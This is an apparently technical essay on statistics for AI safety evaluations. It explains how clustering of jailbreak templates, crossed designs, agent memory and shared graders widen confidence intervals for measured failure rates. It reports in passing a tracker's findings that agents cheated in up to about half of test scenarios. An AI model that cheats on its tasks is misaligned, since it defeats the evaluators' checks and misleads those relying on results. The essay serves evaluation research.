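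An assumption about the templates can do more. Suppose the tester is willing to assume that the templates' own failure rates all lie within a range of width b, such as 0% to 20%, and that verdicts are independent once the template is known. We can then apply Hoeffding's lemma separately to luck in the choice of templates and luck in the verdicts. With k templates of equal size and n verdicts in all, the half-width is

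√((ln(2/δ)/2) × (1/n + b²/k)).

If b is zero, the templates don't matter and the half-width is 4.3 points, the same as for 1,000 independent items. It rises to 7.4 points if b is 0.2 and to 30.7 points if b is 1. The last figure is slightly more than the cluster bound because the formula counts the two sources of randomness separately.

To justify an upper limit near 4%, testers must assume that no template in the population behaves very differently from the ones in the test. The test results can't establish this, since 20 templates may include none of the exceptions. Testers might still defend the assumption with other evidence, such as a large but unsuccessful search for templates that make the model fail.

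### Comparing cheating rates over 25 scenarios

The cheating test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 is at 50.9%.

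If we want to know how these models behave on tasks of this kind in general, we can't count repeated runs of the same scenario as separate units. Suppose the 25 scenarios are independent draws with equal weights. McDiarmid's half-width is then 27.2 points, which gives intervals of 0% to 28.0% for Astra and 23.7% to 78.1% for Grok. These overlap, even though Astra cheated in fewer than one run in 100 and Grok in about half. Applying the inequality directly to the 50.1-point difference doesn't separate the models either, because the half-width for the difference is 54.3 points. A one-sided comparison planned in advance would just separate them, because its margin is 49.0 points.

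Intervals based on relative entropy separate the two models more easily because they account for how close Astra's rate is to zero. Astra's two-sided upper limit is 16.6% and Grok's lower limit is 25.5%. These limits apply if the reader chose the two models before looking at the scores. If the intervals have to be right for all 20 models at once, Astra's upper limit rises to 26.3% and Grok's lower limit falls to 18.5%, so the intervals overlap again.

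Independence between the scenarios is also doubtful, because 25 scenarios in 11 environments must share some environments. Cheating can depend heavily on the environment: on a different benchmark, peralice found that Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated except in two environments, which were enough to raise its average to about 10%. (If that average weights the environments equally, there can be only about 20 of them, since two environments with a rate of 100% would contribute no more than that.)

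If the environments are the units, Gray Swan's test has an n_eff of at most 10.6, which requires the scenarios to be spread as evenly as possible. McDiarmid's half-width is then at least 41.7 percentage points. Relative entropy no longer separates Astra from Grok either, because even with 11 equal environments, Astra's upper limit would be 31.3%, above Grok's lower limit of 15.6%.

Faisal quotes a much narrower published interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, from 1.2% to 7.8% around a rate of 4.1%. If the 25 scenarios are treated as independent units, the relative entropy bound gives an upper limit of 23.7% for the same rate. The normal formula would give an interval about as wide as the published one for 140 independent runs, or for 25 scenarios whose own rates had a standard deviation of 8.4 points. So we can't tell from the width alone whether the interval accounts for the choice of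 scenarios or only for random variation between repeated runs.

The tracker's data allow a more powerful comparison, because Gray Swan publishes results for each model in each environment. If two models were equally likely to be the one that cheated more in any environment, the probability that one of them would cheat more in all 11 would be one in 1,024. The probability that one would cheat more in at least 10 would be 1.2%, which is also significant at the 5% level, but for at least nine it would be 6.5%, which is not. This test requires only that the environments be independent, and it makes use of both models having faced the same tasks. It can show which model tends to cheat more across environments, but not how far apart their true rates are.

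## What if items overlap in several ways at once?

Suppose a tester uses a crossed design, putting the same 50 harmful requests into each of 20 templates. The 1,000 verdicts form a grid, with a row for each template and a column for each request. The rows aren't independent clusters because they all use the same requests, and the columns aren't either because they all use the same templates. Any smaller group of verdicts shares a template or a request with verdicts outside it, so the whole grid has to be treated as one cluster. The half-width is then 136 percentage points, and the interval covers every possible failure rate.

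### Two valid bounds for the grid

We can apply McDiarmid's inequality to the templates and requests themselves, provided the tester drew all 70 independently. Replacing one template can change the 50 verdicts in its row, so its constant is 50/1,000, or 1/20. Replacing one request can change the 20 verdicts in its column, so its constant is 1/50. Then

Σc_i² = 20 × (1/20)² + 50 × (1/50)² = 1/20 + 1/50 = 0.07,

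and the 95% half-width is 35.9 points. Randomness in the model's responses adds nothing, because we can count the luck in a template's 50 responses as part of that template's input, which still affects only one row. *Repeated Bilateral Trade* (2026), a paper on fairness in trading, uses the same argument to prove a "Rectangular McDiarmid Inequality" for sums over pairs of independent inputs from two separate sets.

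For a plain failure rate, an inequality that Svante Janson published in 2004 does better. It uses a dependency graph, whose vertices here are the 1,000 verdicts, with an edge between any two that share a template or a request. We colour the graph so that no two linked verdicts have the same colour, so the verdicts of each colour are independent of each other.

The grid needs 50 colours. The first colour covers template 1 with request 1, template 2 with request 2, and so on to template 20 with request 20. Each further colour pairs every template with the next request, going back to request 1 after request 50. Fewer colours wouldn't be enough, because the 50 verdicts in each row share a template and so must all have different colours.

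The measured rate is the average of the 50 colours' failure rates, each of which comes from 20 independent verdicts. The colours depend on one another because they reuse the same templates and requests, but this doesn't matter. The exponential function is convex, so the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. If A_k is the failure rate in colour k and p is the true rate, then for any s > 0

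E[exp(s(measured rate − p))] ≤ average over k of E[exp(s(A_k − p))] ≤ exp(s² / (8 × 20)).

The first step makes no assumption about how the colours are related. The second applies Hoeffding's lemma to 20 independent verdicts. The rest of the proof is the same as for 20 independent items, so n_eff is 20 and the half-width is 30.4 points.

In general, Janson's inequality is

P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / (χ Σc_i²)),

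where f is a sum, c_i is the range of its i-th term and χ is the fractional chromatic number of the graph. In the grid, each c_i is 1/1,000 and χ is 50, so the denominator is 0.05, compared with 0.07 from McDiarmid's inequality.

### What makes the colouring fractional?

A fractional colouring replaces the fixed colours with a random choice. As *Concentration Inequalities in Locally Dependent Spaces* (2012) explains, we draw a random set of verdicts with no links between them, so that every verdict has at least a 1/χ chance of being in the set. The fractional chromatic number is the smallest χ for which this is possible. In the grid, we can match the 20 templates at random with 20 different requests, which gives every verdict a 1/50 chance. We can't give every verdict a higher chance, because a set without links contains at most one verdict per template, or 20 of the 1,000.

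The fractional number equals the ordinary number of colours in this grid, but it can be smaller elsewhere. Suppose five verdicts form a ring in which each shares a source with the next. An ordinary colouring needs three colours. Picking one of the five non-neighbouring pairs at random instead gives each verdict a 2/5 chance of selection, so χ is 5/2, or 2.5.

When χ is hard to compute, Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, suggest replacing it with the largest number of links any one verdict has, plus one. In the grid this is 49 + 19 + 1 = 69, which gives a half-width of 35.7 points.

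### Counting verdicts per source

McDiarmid's bound for the grid is wider than Janson's because it adds the worst case for templates to the worst case for requests, and the two can't happen together. If the templates alone determine the verdicts, replacing a request doesn't change any of them.

Gavinsky, Saks and colleagues (2012), in *A Tail Bound for Read-k Families of Functions*, avoid this without a graph. They assume that the verdicts are functions of independent sources and each source affects at most k verdicts. The relative-entropy bound then holds with its exponent divided by k. In the grid, k is 50, so the effective number of units is again 20. The one-sided upper limits are 21.8% for 30 failures and 13.9% for none, the same as for 20 templates with separate requests.

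This bound can be tighter than Janson's. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each hold one conversation with each of the others, and a tester marks the three conversations. Every two conversations share an agent, so χ is 3, but each agent is in only two conversations, so k is 2.

In general, the division by k can't be improved. *Concentration from Product Moments via an Additional Element of Randomness* (Saks, Srinivasan and Valieva, 2026) repeats the example that shows why, in which each source produces k identical outcomes. A grid produces such identical outcomes in the same worst case as separate clusters, when each template makes the model fail on every request or on none.

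The tester can get a narrower interval from the same number of model runs by using more templates and requests. Suppose the tester writes 100 of each and runs only 1,000 of the 10,000 possible combinations, chosen so that every template and every request appears ten times. Each source now affects ten verdicts, so n_eff is 100 and the half-width falls from 30.4 to 13.6 points. This design requires the tester to write 80 more templates and 50 more requests.

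Crossing can also be hidden in what looks like a simple list of templates. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studies a measurement taken with 36 wrappers, which combine six versions of an evaluation arm with six versions of a deployment arm. A reliability coefficient for the full design, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.629 if the 36 wrappers count as separate draws but 0.257 if the analysis accounts for the crossing. The same mistake would make the confidence interval for a failure rate too narrow. If a tester makes 36 templates by combining six openings with six endings, each opening affects a sixth of the verdicts, so n_eff is 6. The half-width is then 55.4 points, instead of the 22.6 that 36 separate templates would give.

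### Which claim does each interval support?

The tester may want to treat some sources as fixed. If the 20 templates are fixed, the independent inputs are the 50 requests, each with a constant of 1/50, and the half-width is 19.2 points.

| Drawn at random | Half-width | Upper limit, 30 failures | Upper limit, no failures | The claim covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Templates and requests | 30.4 points | 21.8% | 13.9% | New requests in new templates |
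| Templates only | 30.4 points | 21.8% | 13.9% | These 50 requests in new templates |
| Requests only | 19.2 points | 12.8% | 5.8% | New requests in these 20 templates |
| Responses only | 4.3 points | 4.5% | 0.3% | New responses to these 1,000 prompts |

The requests-only interval would be misleading as evidence about jailbreaks in general, because attackers write new templates. The intervals in the first two rows are equally wide, so a tester who already accounts for uncertainty about templates can also generalize to new requests without widening the interval.

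That is only true of worst-case bounds. An estimated variance does depend on the requests. If v_T is the variance between templates, v_R the variance between requests, and v_E everything else in a single verdict, the measured rate has variance

v_T/20 + v_R/50 + v_E/1,000.

Suppose the true rate is 3%, and templates account for 10% of a verdict's variance, requests for 30% and everything else for 60%. The normal half-width is then 3.6 points. It would be 2.6 points if each template had its own 50 requests. A tester who ignored all the overlaps would report 1.1 points.

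Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimates components of this kind from small crossed pilot studies and uses them to decide where further model calls would reduce the error most. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the mean score. Terms involving the prompt's wording accounted for 2.7%, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Adding questions would therefore reduce the error more than adding wordings.

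I expect jailbreak templates to matter more than this. Messing's method requires prompt variants to keep the task the same, but one jailbreak may ask for a story while another may pose as a system administrator. Like clustered standard errors, estimated variances also can't reflect a dangerous kind of template that the tester never sampled.

### Scores that are not sums

Janson's inequality applies to sums, so it covers failure rates but not every score. In *McDiarmid-Type Inequalities for Graph-Dependent Variables and Stability Bounds*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved the first version of McDiarmid's inequality for dependency graphs. It holds for any score with bounded differences.

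They start with graphs that are trees, meaning connected graphs without loops. For a tree, the sum Σc_i² in McDiarmid's inequality becomes

c_min² + Σ(c_i + c_j)²,

where the sum runs over the edges and c_min is the smallest constant. The proof looks at the inputs one at a time, from the tips of the tree towards a root. Given the inputs already seen, a new input i can change the probabilities of only one unseen input, its neighbour j on the way to the root. The forecast of the score therefore moves by at most c_i + c_j, where independence would have limited it to c_i. If the graph is a forest, which is a set of separate trees, the contributions of the trees add up.

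For other graphs, Zhang and colleagues merge vertices into groups until the links between groups form a forest. This works well if the graph is nearly a forest. Suppose 900 of 1,000 items are separate and the other 100 form 25 chains of four, in which each item shares a source only with its neighbours. For a plain average, the forest bound gives a half-width of 4.8 points, compared with 4.9 if each chain is treated as one cluster and 6.1 by Janson's inequality. But the forest bound does not help with the crossed grid, because no merging improves on treating all 1,000 verdicts as one unit.

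Another extension keeps Janson's constant but applies only to decomposable scores. Zhang and Amini explain that a score is decomposable if, for every fractional colouring, it can be written as a weighted sum of parts, each of which uses only the verdicts of one colour and has the same bounded-difference constants as the score. A failure rate meets this condition.

The share of requests that succeed with at least one template does not, because whether a request counts as a success depends on all 20 verdicts in its column, and these have 20 different colours. If the templates are random, no inequality can give a useful interval for this score, because a single new template that works on everything would move it from 0% to 100%. If the templates are fixed, the score is an ordinary proportion of 50 independent requests, so it has an exact interval.

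Zhang later combined the two extensions, splitting a decomposable score into forests instead of independent sets. The resulting bound is never worse than Janson's, but the improvement can be small. In Zhang's example, three variables depend on one another and six more are independent of all the others. If each has range c, the denominator of the exponent falls from 27c² under Janson's inequality to 20.25c² under Zhang's, which makes the interval 13% narrower. The plain McDiarmid inequality, with the three dependent variables treated as one cluster, gives 9c² + 6c², or 15c², so its interval is narrower than Zhang's and 25% narrower than Janson's.

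### The tester must know the graph

All of these bounds take the dependency graph as given, so a missing edge can make them wrong. Suppose a tester treats 1,000 items as separate, but 200 of them come from one public dataset that may or may not have been in the model's training data. If the choice of dataset was random, it is a single input that can change 200 verdicts. Σc_i² is then 0.2² + 800 × 0.001² = 0.0408, and the half-width is 27.4 points instead of 4.3.

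Zhang and Amini prefer graphs to methods that measure the strength of dependence, because it is often much easier to tell whether two data points are dependent than how strongly. This is true in an evaluation if the tester has records of where each item came from. Checking the results for correlations can't replace those records, because it can miss dependence. Suppose two verdicts are independent fair coin flips, and a third is a failure exactly when the first two differ. Every pair is independent, so no correlation would show up, but any two verdicts determine the third. A dependency graph has to account for groups as well as pairs, so a graph with no edges would be wrong here.

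The guarantee still holds if the graph includes an unnecessary edge. The extra edge can only widen the interval, so a tester who is unsure whether two items share a source should link them.

### Agents with memory

Verdicts can also depend on each other through time. If an agent keeps notes from one test episode to the next, an early episode can influence later ones even when the tasks are unrelated.

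The simplest assumption is m-dependence, which means that groups of verdicts more than m episodes apart are independent. If the tester draws the tasks independently and the agent sees the last four task descriptions along with the current one, the verdicts are 4-dependent. We can give every fifth episode the same colour, so χ is at most 5. With 1,000 episodes, n_eff is 200 and the half-width is 9.6 points. Zhang's bound for general scores replaces the factor of m + 1 with about 4m, which gives 17.2 points.

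To check m-dependence, a tester has to know what the memory contains. The assumption fails if the agent sees its own last four answers instead of the last four tasks. Each answer may reflect earlier ones, so episode 1 can influence episode 1,000. Wiping the memory after every fifth episode prevents this, but limiting the memory to four episodes doesn't.

For influence that fades without ending, mathematicians use mixing bounds. The mixing time T is roughly the number of steps after which the starting state hardly affects the probabilities of later states. Saks and colleagues quote an earlier bound for Markov chains, which are processes in which the next step depends only on the current state. If the long-run failure rate is μ, the chance that the measured rate over n steps exceeds μ by a fraction δ, up to 1, is at most a constant times

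exp(−δ²μn / (72T)).

The constant depends on the starting state. Even if it is 1, an agent with a long-run failure rate of 3% and a mixing time of ten episodes must run for about 72,000 episodes before the bound guarantees at most a 5% chance of measuring a rate of 6% or more. Saks and colleagues improve the factor of 72 to 6(1 − μ) for small δ, but the bound still depends on n/T. They note that no bound using only the mixing time can improve that dependence by more than a constant factor.

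Evaluators also don't know T, which is a larger problem. Suppose that in each episode an agent has a one in 2,000 chance of writing a note that makes it fail in every later episode. Its long-run failure rate is 100%. A test of 1,000 episodes has a 61% chance of ending before the agent writes the note, and evaluators couldn't tell from those results that the mixing time is long.

### Coupling bounds

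Coupling lets us describe fading influence in more detail. We imagine two copies of the process whose histories differ at one step, then let them continue so that they agree as often as their probabilities allow. The forecast of the score can differ between the copies only to the extent that their later steps disagree.

Li (2026), in *Matrix-Decoupled Concentration for Autoregressive Sequences*, turns this into a bound of McDiarmid's form for autoregressive sequences, in which each step can depend on all the earlier ones. Let H_ij be the most that changing step i alone can alter the probabilities at step j, with all the other steps before j held fixed. Adding up the direct and indirect influences gives the matrix

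Γ = I + H + H² + …,

and Li's inequality replaces each constant c_i with Σ_j Γ_ij c_j, which also counts the effects of step i on later steps.

Suppose each verdict in a series can directly change the failure probability of the next by at most α and has no other direct effect. The half-width is then at most the half-width for independent verdicts divided by 1 − α. For 1,000 episodes, this bound is 5.4 points if α is 0.2, 8.6 points if α is 0.5 and 42.9 points if α is 0.9. But α is a maximum over every possible history, including those that never occur in the test, so the tester can't estimate it reliably from the verdicts. Li lists a version based on average influence as future work.

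Li's main application is to the tokens (words or parts of words) in a single model response. For a score that depends only on the last token, Li proves a bound that doesn't grow with the length of the response, provided the total influence on any one token is at most some α below 1. Ordinary text can easily break this condition. For example, if a model repeats a name from earlier in its response, changing the earlier name would almost certainly change the later one.

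The condition is also unnecessary for a single score of this kind. If the score lies in an interval of length c, Hoeffding's lemma gives the bound exp(−2t²/c²), however the tokens depend on each other. Li's exponent is smaller by a factor of (1 − α)². An evaluator who gives each response one verdict can treat the whole response as one input.

### Reusing an item with fresh randomness

Birrell (2026), in *A Generalized McDiarmid Inequality*, studies another kind of repetition, called sample reuse. Each main sample is combined with many auxiliary random draws, much as a tester might collect many responses to each prompt. As the number of auxiliary draws grows, the bound approaches the one for scores averaged over those draws, so only the uncertainty from the main samples remains.

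Birrell assumes that the main samples and auxiliary draws are all independent. A tester can arrange this by drawing prompts at random and generating each response in a fresh session with its own random seed. The result doesn't cover memory between sessions, or a test set that developers reuse while improving a model. The result's main advantage is that it allows scores with no upper limit. Birrell notes that McDiarmid's original inequality has better constants when the differences are uniformly bounded, as they are for pass/fail verdicts.

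### Separate histories

To measure the effects of memory without assuming how quickly it fades, a tester can run many separate histories. For example, 1,000 episodes could consist of 50 histories of 20 episodes, each starting with an empty memory and its own randomly drawn tasks. The histories are independent clusters, so the half-width is 19.2 points, and the upper limit after no failures is 5.8%. The tester can verify the independence by checking that the histories share no files, accounts or other stored state. The rate applies to an agent's first 20 episodes, so a claim about agents that run for 1,000 episodes would need histories of that length.

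## What does a shared grader do to the interval?

Even when every item is fresh and every history is separate, the same grader usually marks all the responses. The effect on the interval depends on whether the claim is about that grader alone and whether the grader sees one response at a time.

If the tester chooses a grader in advance and has it mark each response separately, verdicts on independent items are independent, because the grader is a fixed rule for turning a response into a pass or a failure. The rule can involve chance, as when a language model samples its verdicts, provided each verdict uses a new, independent random draw. In the running example, every c_i is still 0.001 and the half-width is still 4.3 points.

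This interval is for the rate at which the grader flags failures, which can differ from the true failure rate. A grader that wrongly flags 3% of safe responses would flag about 30 of every 1,000 responses from a model that never fails.

### One grader out of many

A developer may want a claim that would hold for any reasonable grader. The grader is then one random draw from a population of acceptable graders, and replacing it could change all 1,000 verdicts. The grader's constant is therefore 1, and the half-width is 136 points. Adding items doesn't help, because the grader's constant stays at 1. Splitting the items evenly among several independently drawn graders reduces each one's constant, but bringing the half-width down to 10 points would take more than 200 graders.

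McDiarmid's bound is this wide because it allows for one acceptable grader that flags everything and another that flags nothing. Real graders differ less, though the differences can still be large. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected responses from six models to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then graded all the responses under 12 sets of instructions, which produced 28,812 judgments. All 12 sets used the same definition of harm. Half asked the grader to assess a response claim by claim, and half asked for an overall judgment. Some sets in each half also gave the grader an expert persona.

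The measured harm rate of one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the instructions. McDiarmid's half-width for 400 items is about 7 points, so the intervals for those two rates don't overlap. Most of the variation came from small changes in phrasing rather than from the persona or the claim-by-claim format. Among instructions of the same type, rewording alone moved DeepSeek's rate by up to 20.1 points.

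A model with a low harm rate under one set of grader instructions could have a much higher rate under another. Changing the instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate from 4.8% to 21.9%, but GPT-4.1's only from 3.2% to 5.2%. The effect also varied by type of request. The rate for copyright requests, a quarter of the benchmark, moved by 39.6 percentage points, while the rate for chemical and biological requests moved by 4.3. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which instructions were most accurate.

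If the flag rates of all acceptable graders lie within a range of b points, each is within b points of their average. The half-width for the average is then at most 4.3 + b points. This would be 6.4 points with GPT-4.1's range of 2.1 points, and 21.4 with Sonnet's range of 17.1. A tester who has used only one grader can't tell which of these is closer to their own case.

Changing the grading model can matter even more than changing its instructions. Messing analysed 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, using three grading models. Differences in overall strictness between the graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the mean score, and disagreements over particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the grading instructions contributed less than 0.5% on its own, which seems to contradict the HarmBench result, but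 the interaction between wording and grader contributed 12.4%, so rewording affected different graders differently. An experiment with a single grader can't separate that interaction from the effect of wording alone.

In this safety test and another on political ideology, Messing found that standard errors ignoring such variation were 53% to 70% too small, so the intervals should have been two to three times as wide. Coverage also gets worse as the number of items grows, because the interval narrows while the grader's contribution to the error stays the same.

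*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) found still larger differences in Garak, a program that attacks a model automatically and reports how often the attacks succeed. Most of Garak's own graders look for set words or patterns. When a language model graded the same responses, it disagreed with them on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of them. Reported success rates could vary by up to 33% in either direction. Keyword matching is crude, so good graders probably differ less than this.

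### Sharing the items among a fixed panel

A tester can avoid the vacuous bound by naming a panel of graders and making a claim about their average. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) assigns graders to items in rotation, so each marks an equal share. In the running example, five graders would mark 200 responses each. The assignment is fixed in advance, so the 1,000 verdicts are still independent and the half-width is still 4.3 points. The expected score is now the average flag rate of the five graders, and the tester needs no extra grading.

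Picking one of the five at random to mark everything would be much worse. If σ² is the variance of the graders' average strictness within a panel of size K, and the tester uses k of them on every item, the choice of graders adds

(σ²/k) × (K − k)/(K − 1)

to the variance of the score. With five graders, this is σ² for one grader, σ²/6 for three and zero for all five.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, with five models that also served as the graders. Each method they compared used five grading calls per conversation. A single randomly chosen grader ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of repetitions, compared with 20% for rotation. Rotation removes only differences between panel members, so any error that all five make remains in the average.

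### Graders that see several responses at once

To save money, testers often put many responses into one prompt and ask a language model to grade them all. Each verdict can then depend on the other responses and on the verdicts the grader has already written. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) call a grader separable if a response gets the same verdict regardless of its position in the prompt and what else the prompt contains.

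One study tested five small open-weight models on 2,000 items for each of three tasks, in batches of 25. Shuffling the items into new random batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions on the two harder tasks, spotting harmful comments and marking short answers. This was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than relabelling the items or rewording the instructions changed. For four larger models, shuffling changed 6% to 15% of decisions. On an easier task, star ratings for reviews, it changed less than 4%.

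Checking the grader's accuracy wouldn't have revealed the problem. Agreement with human labels was almost the same for batches as for single items, because the verdicts changed in both directions. Taking a majority vote over nine orderings of each batch removed less than half of the changes. Batching also shifted some verdicts consistently, and the majority verdict from 15 random batches differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8.4% to 17.8% of cases.

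A batch counts as a cluster in McDiarmid's inequality. If the tester splits 1,000 independent items into 40 batches of 25, and the grader marks each batch in a fresh session, n_eff is 40 and the half-width is 21.5 points. The relative-entropy upper limit for 30 failures rises from 4.5% to 14.5%. If the tester treated the items as the inputs instead, the half-width would be 107 points, because replacing one item could change all 25 verdicts in its batch. If the grader marks all 1,000 responses in a single session, there is only one independent unit.

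The actual increase in variance could be much smaller, or the variance could even fall. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three commercial models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches, each in a random order. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 73.0% of proposals that came after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came after an acceptance. This tendency to alternate makes the acceptance rate within a batch slightly more stable.

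However, the graders were stricter in some batches than in others. In Li and Ding's statistical model, a shift of one standard deviation in a grader's strictness changed the odds of acceptance by a factor of about two for Gemini and about three for GPT-5.4-mini. A shift like this moves many verdicts in the same direction, so it widens the interval. Li and Ding resample whole batches to compute their own intervals.

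The simplest solution is to mark one response per prompt. Xie and Alanwar recommend this for ambiguous items, and point out that the tester can avoid most of the extra computation by storing and reusing the model's processing of the shared instructions.

A grader can also change during the run. Suppose a provider updates the grading model after 600 items, on a date unrelated to the results. The verdicts are still independent and the half-width is still 4.3 points, but the interval is now for a weighted average of the two graders' flag rates, with 60% of the weight on the old grader and 40% on the new one. If a human grader instead becomes more lenient after reading many shocking responses, early items influence later verdicts, and the whole session is one cluster.

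### Do panels cancel out errors?

Another common precaution is to have several models mark every response and take a majority vote. This works well if the graders make different mistakes. If three graders each wrongly flag 3% of safe responses independently, a majority wrongly flags only 0.26%. But if any two graders' errors have a correlation of 0.56, the chance that two particular graders both flag a safe response is 0.03² + 0.56 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 1.7%, so the majority wrongly flags safe responses at least that often.

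That correlation comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which three leading models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, even though the models came from different companies. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60.

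The number of effective votes is the number of graders, k, divided by the design effect, 1 + (k − 1) rho, where rho is now the average correlation between the graders' errors. The three leading models provide about 1.4 effective votes. A panel of ten, made from five smaller models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and about 3.5 effective votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which gives 2.2 effective votes. Adding more graders with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or 2.6.

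Kohli's graders had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, so the figure may not apply to safety verdicts. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. If their errors had been independent, the panel would have been right on about 94%. Effective votes also measure only how much averaging reduces the variance of the errors, so they don't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

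Adding graders also doesn't add independent inputs. If ten graders each mark the same 1,000 responses, the tester has 10,000 votes but only 1,000 independent inputs, so the half-width is 4.3 percentage points, not the 1.4 that 10,000 independent inputs would give. Hossain and colleagues compared a test that counted every vote as independent with one that counted each pair of responses once. In up to 28% of comparisons, the difference was significant only under the test that counted every vote.

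### Correcting for known error rates

If we know how often a fixed grader makes each kind of mistake, we can work back from the flag rate to the rate of real failures. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of safe responses that it passes. Let θ be the real failure rate. Flags come from real failures that the grader catches and from safe responses that it flags by mistake, so

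flag rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (flag rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. If the grader in the running example has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the corrected rate is (0.03 − 0.01) / 0.79, or 2.5%.

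The denominator, known as Youden's J, also determines the width of the interval. Replacing one item changes the measured rate by at most 0.001, so it changes the corrected rate by at most 0.001/J. With J = 0.79, McDiarmid's half-width grows from 4.3 to 5.4 points. Correcting both ends of the exact interval changes it from 2.0%–4.3% to 1.3%–4.1%.

The correction can raise or lower the upper limit, depending on the kind of error. With these error rates, the one-sided exact limit falls from 4.05% to 3.9%, because the correction removes more false flags than it adds missed failures. If the grader never flagged a safe response but still caught only 80% of failures, the limit would rise to 4.05%/0.8, or 5.1%, and the result would no longer support a claim that the model fails less than 5% of the time.

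The tester doesn't need the specificity to get an upper limit on θ. The grader's flags include every real failure it catches, so θ can't exceed the flag rate divided by the sensitivity.

### Estimating the error rates from human labels

In practice, testers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity by comparing the grader with people, whose labels count as the truth. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate when people have labelled m₁ real failures and m₀ safe responses. It is 1/J² times the sum of

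- flag rate × (1 − flag rate) / n,
- (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀, and
- θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁.

In simulations with 1,000 graded items and 200 human labels, uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true rate, for most values of that rate. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

Suppose people label another 200 responses drawn in the same way as the original 1,000. At a real failure rate of 2.5%, they would find five failures on average. If the grader catches four of those five and wrongly flags two of the 195 safe responses, its estimated error rates are the ones above. The normal half-width for the corrected rate is then 2.5 points, compared with 1.3 if the error rates were known exactly. The 200 human labels alone would give a half-width of 2.2 points, so in this case the tester would get a narrower interval by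 ignoring the grader.

To get a 95% upper limit on the failure rate, we can use exact limits for the flag rate and the sensitivity, allowing each a 2.5% chance of error. The flag rate is then at most 4.3%, but catching four failures out of five shows only that the sensitivity is at least 28%. Dividing 4.3% by 28% gives an upper limit of 15%, compared with 5.2% from the human labels alone, with five failures in 200.

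A tester can estimate the grader's sensitivity better by collecting known failures. If the grader catches 80 out of 100, its sensitivity is at least 71% and the upper limit falls to 6.0%. This works only if those failures are as easy to catch as the ones the tested model produces.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, study the same problem as a test of whether a failure rate is below a safety threshold, and call the cost of not knowing the error rates the "Oracle Gap". For a threshold of 5%, their formula certifies the model in the running example with up to 38 flags if the error rates are known. With the 200 human labels, it allows only 27, so the 30 flags would pass in the first case and fail in the second. (The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is rough with only five labelled failures.)

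Even with unlimited graded responses, a grader isn't always worth using. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when correcting for the grader's errors beats using the same number of human labels directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the condition implies that both must be at least 97.3% at a failure rate of 3%. If both are 90%, the correction helps only for failure rates between 17% and 83%. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on human preference votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, and none was accurate enough.

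Restricting the error rates to plausible values can reduce the noise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, but keeps each error rate within a 75% interval calculated from the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% with responses also grouped by the grader's confidence. The method adds some bias, because the true error rates may lie outside those intervals. A smaller average error improves the estimate, but it doesn't guarantee the coverage that a safety limit needs.

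### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the flag rate in the large sample and add the average difference between human and grader verdicts in the labelled sample:

estimate = flag rate + average of (human verdict − grader verdict).

Among the 200 labelled responses above, people find five failures and the grader flags six, so the average difference is −0.5 percentage points and the estimate is again 2.5%. The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the grader is, as long as the labelled responses are a random sample from the same population and the tester didn't use them to build the grader.

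A bad grader still makes the interval wider. *PPI++*, a 2023 refinement, deals with this by giving the grader's verdicts a weight λ:

estimate = human failure rate + λ × (flag rate in the large sample − flag rate in the labelled sample).

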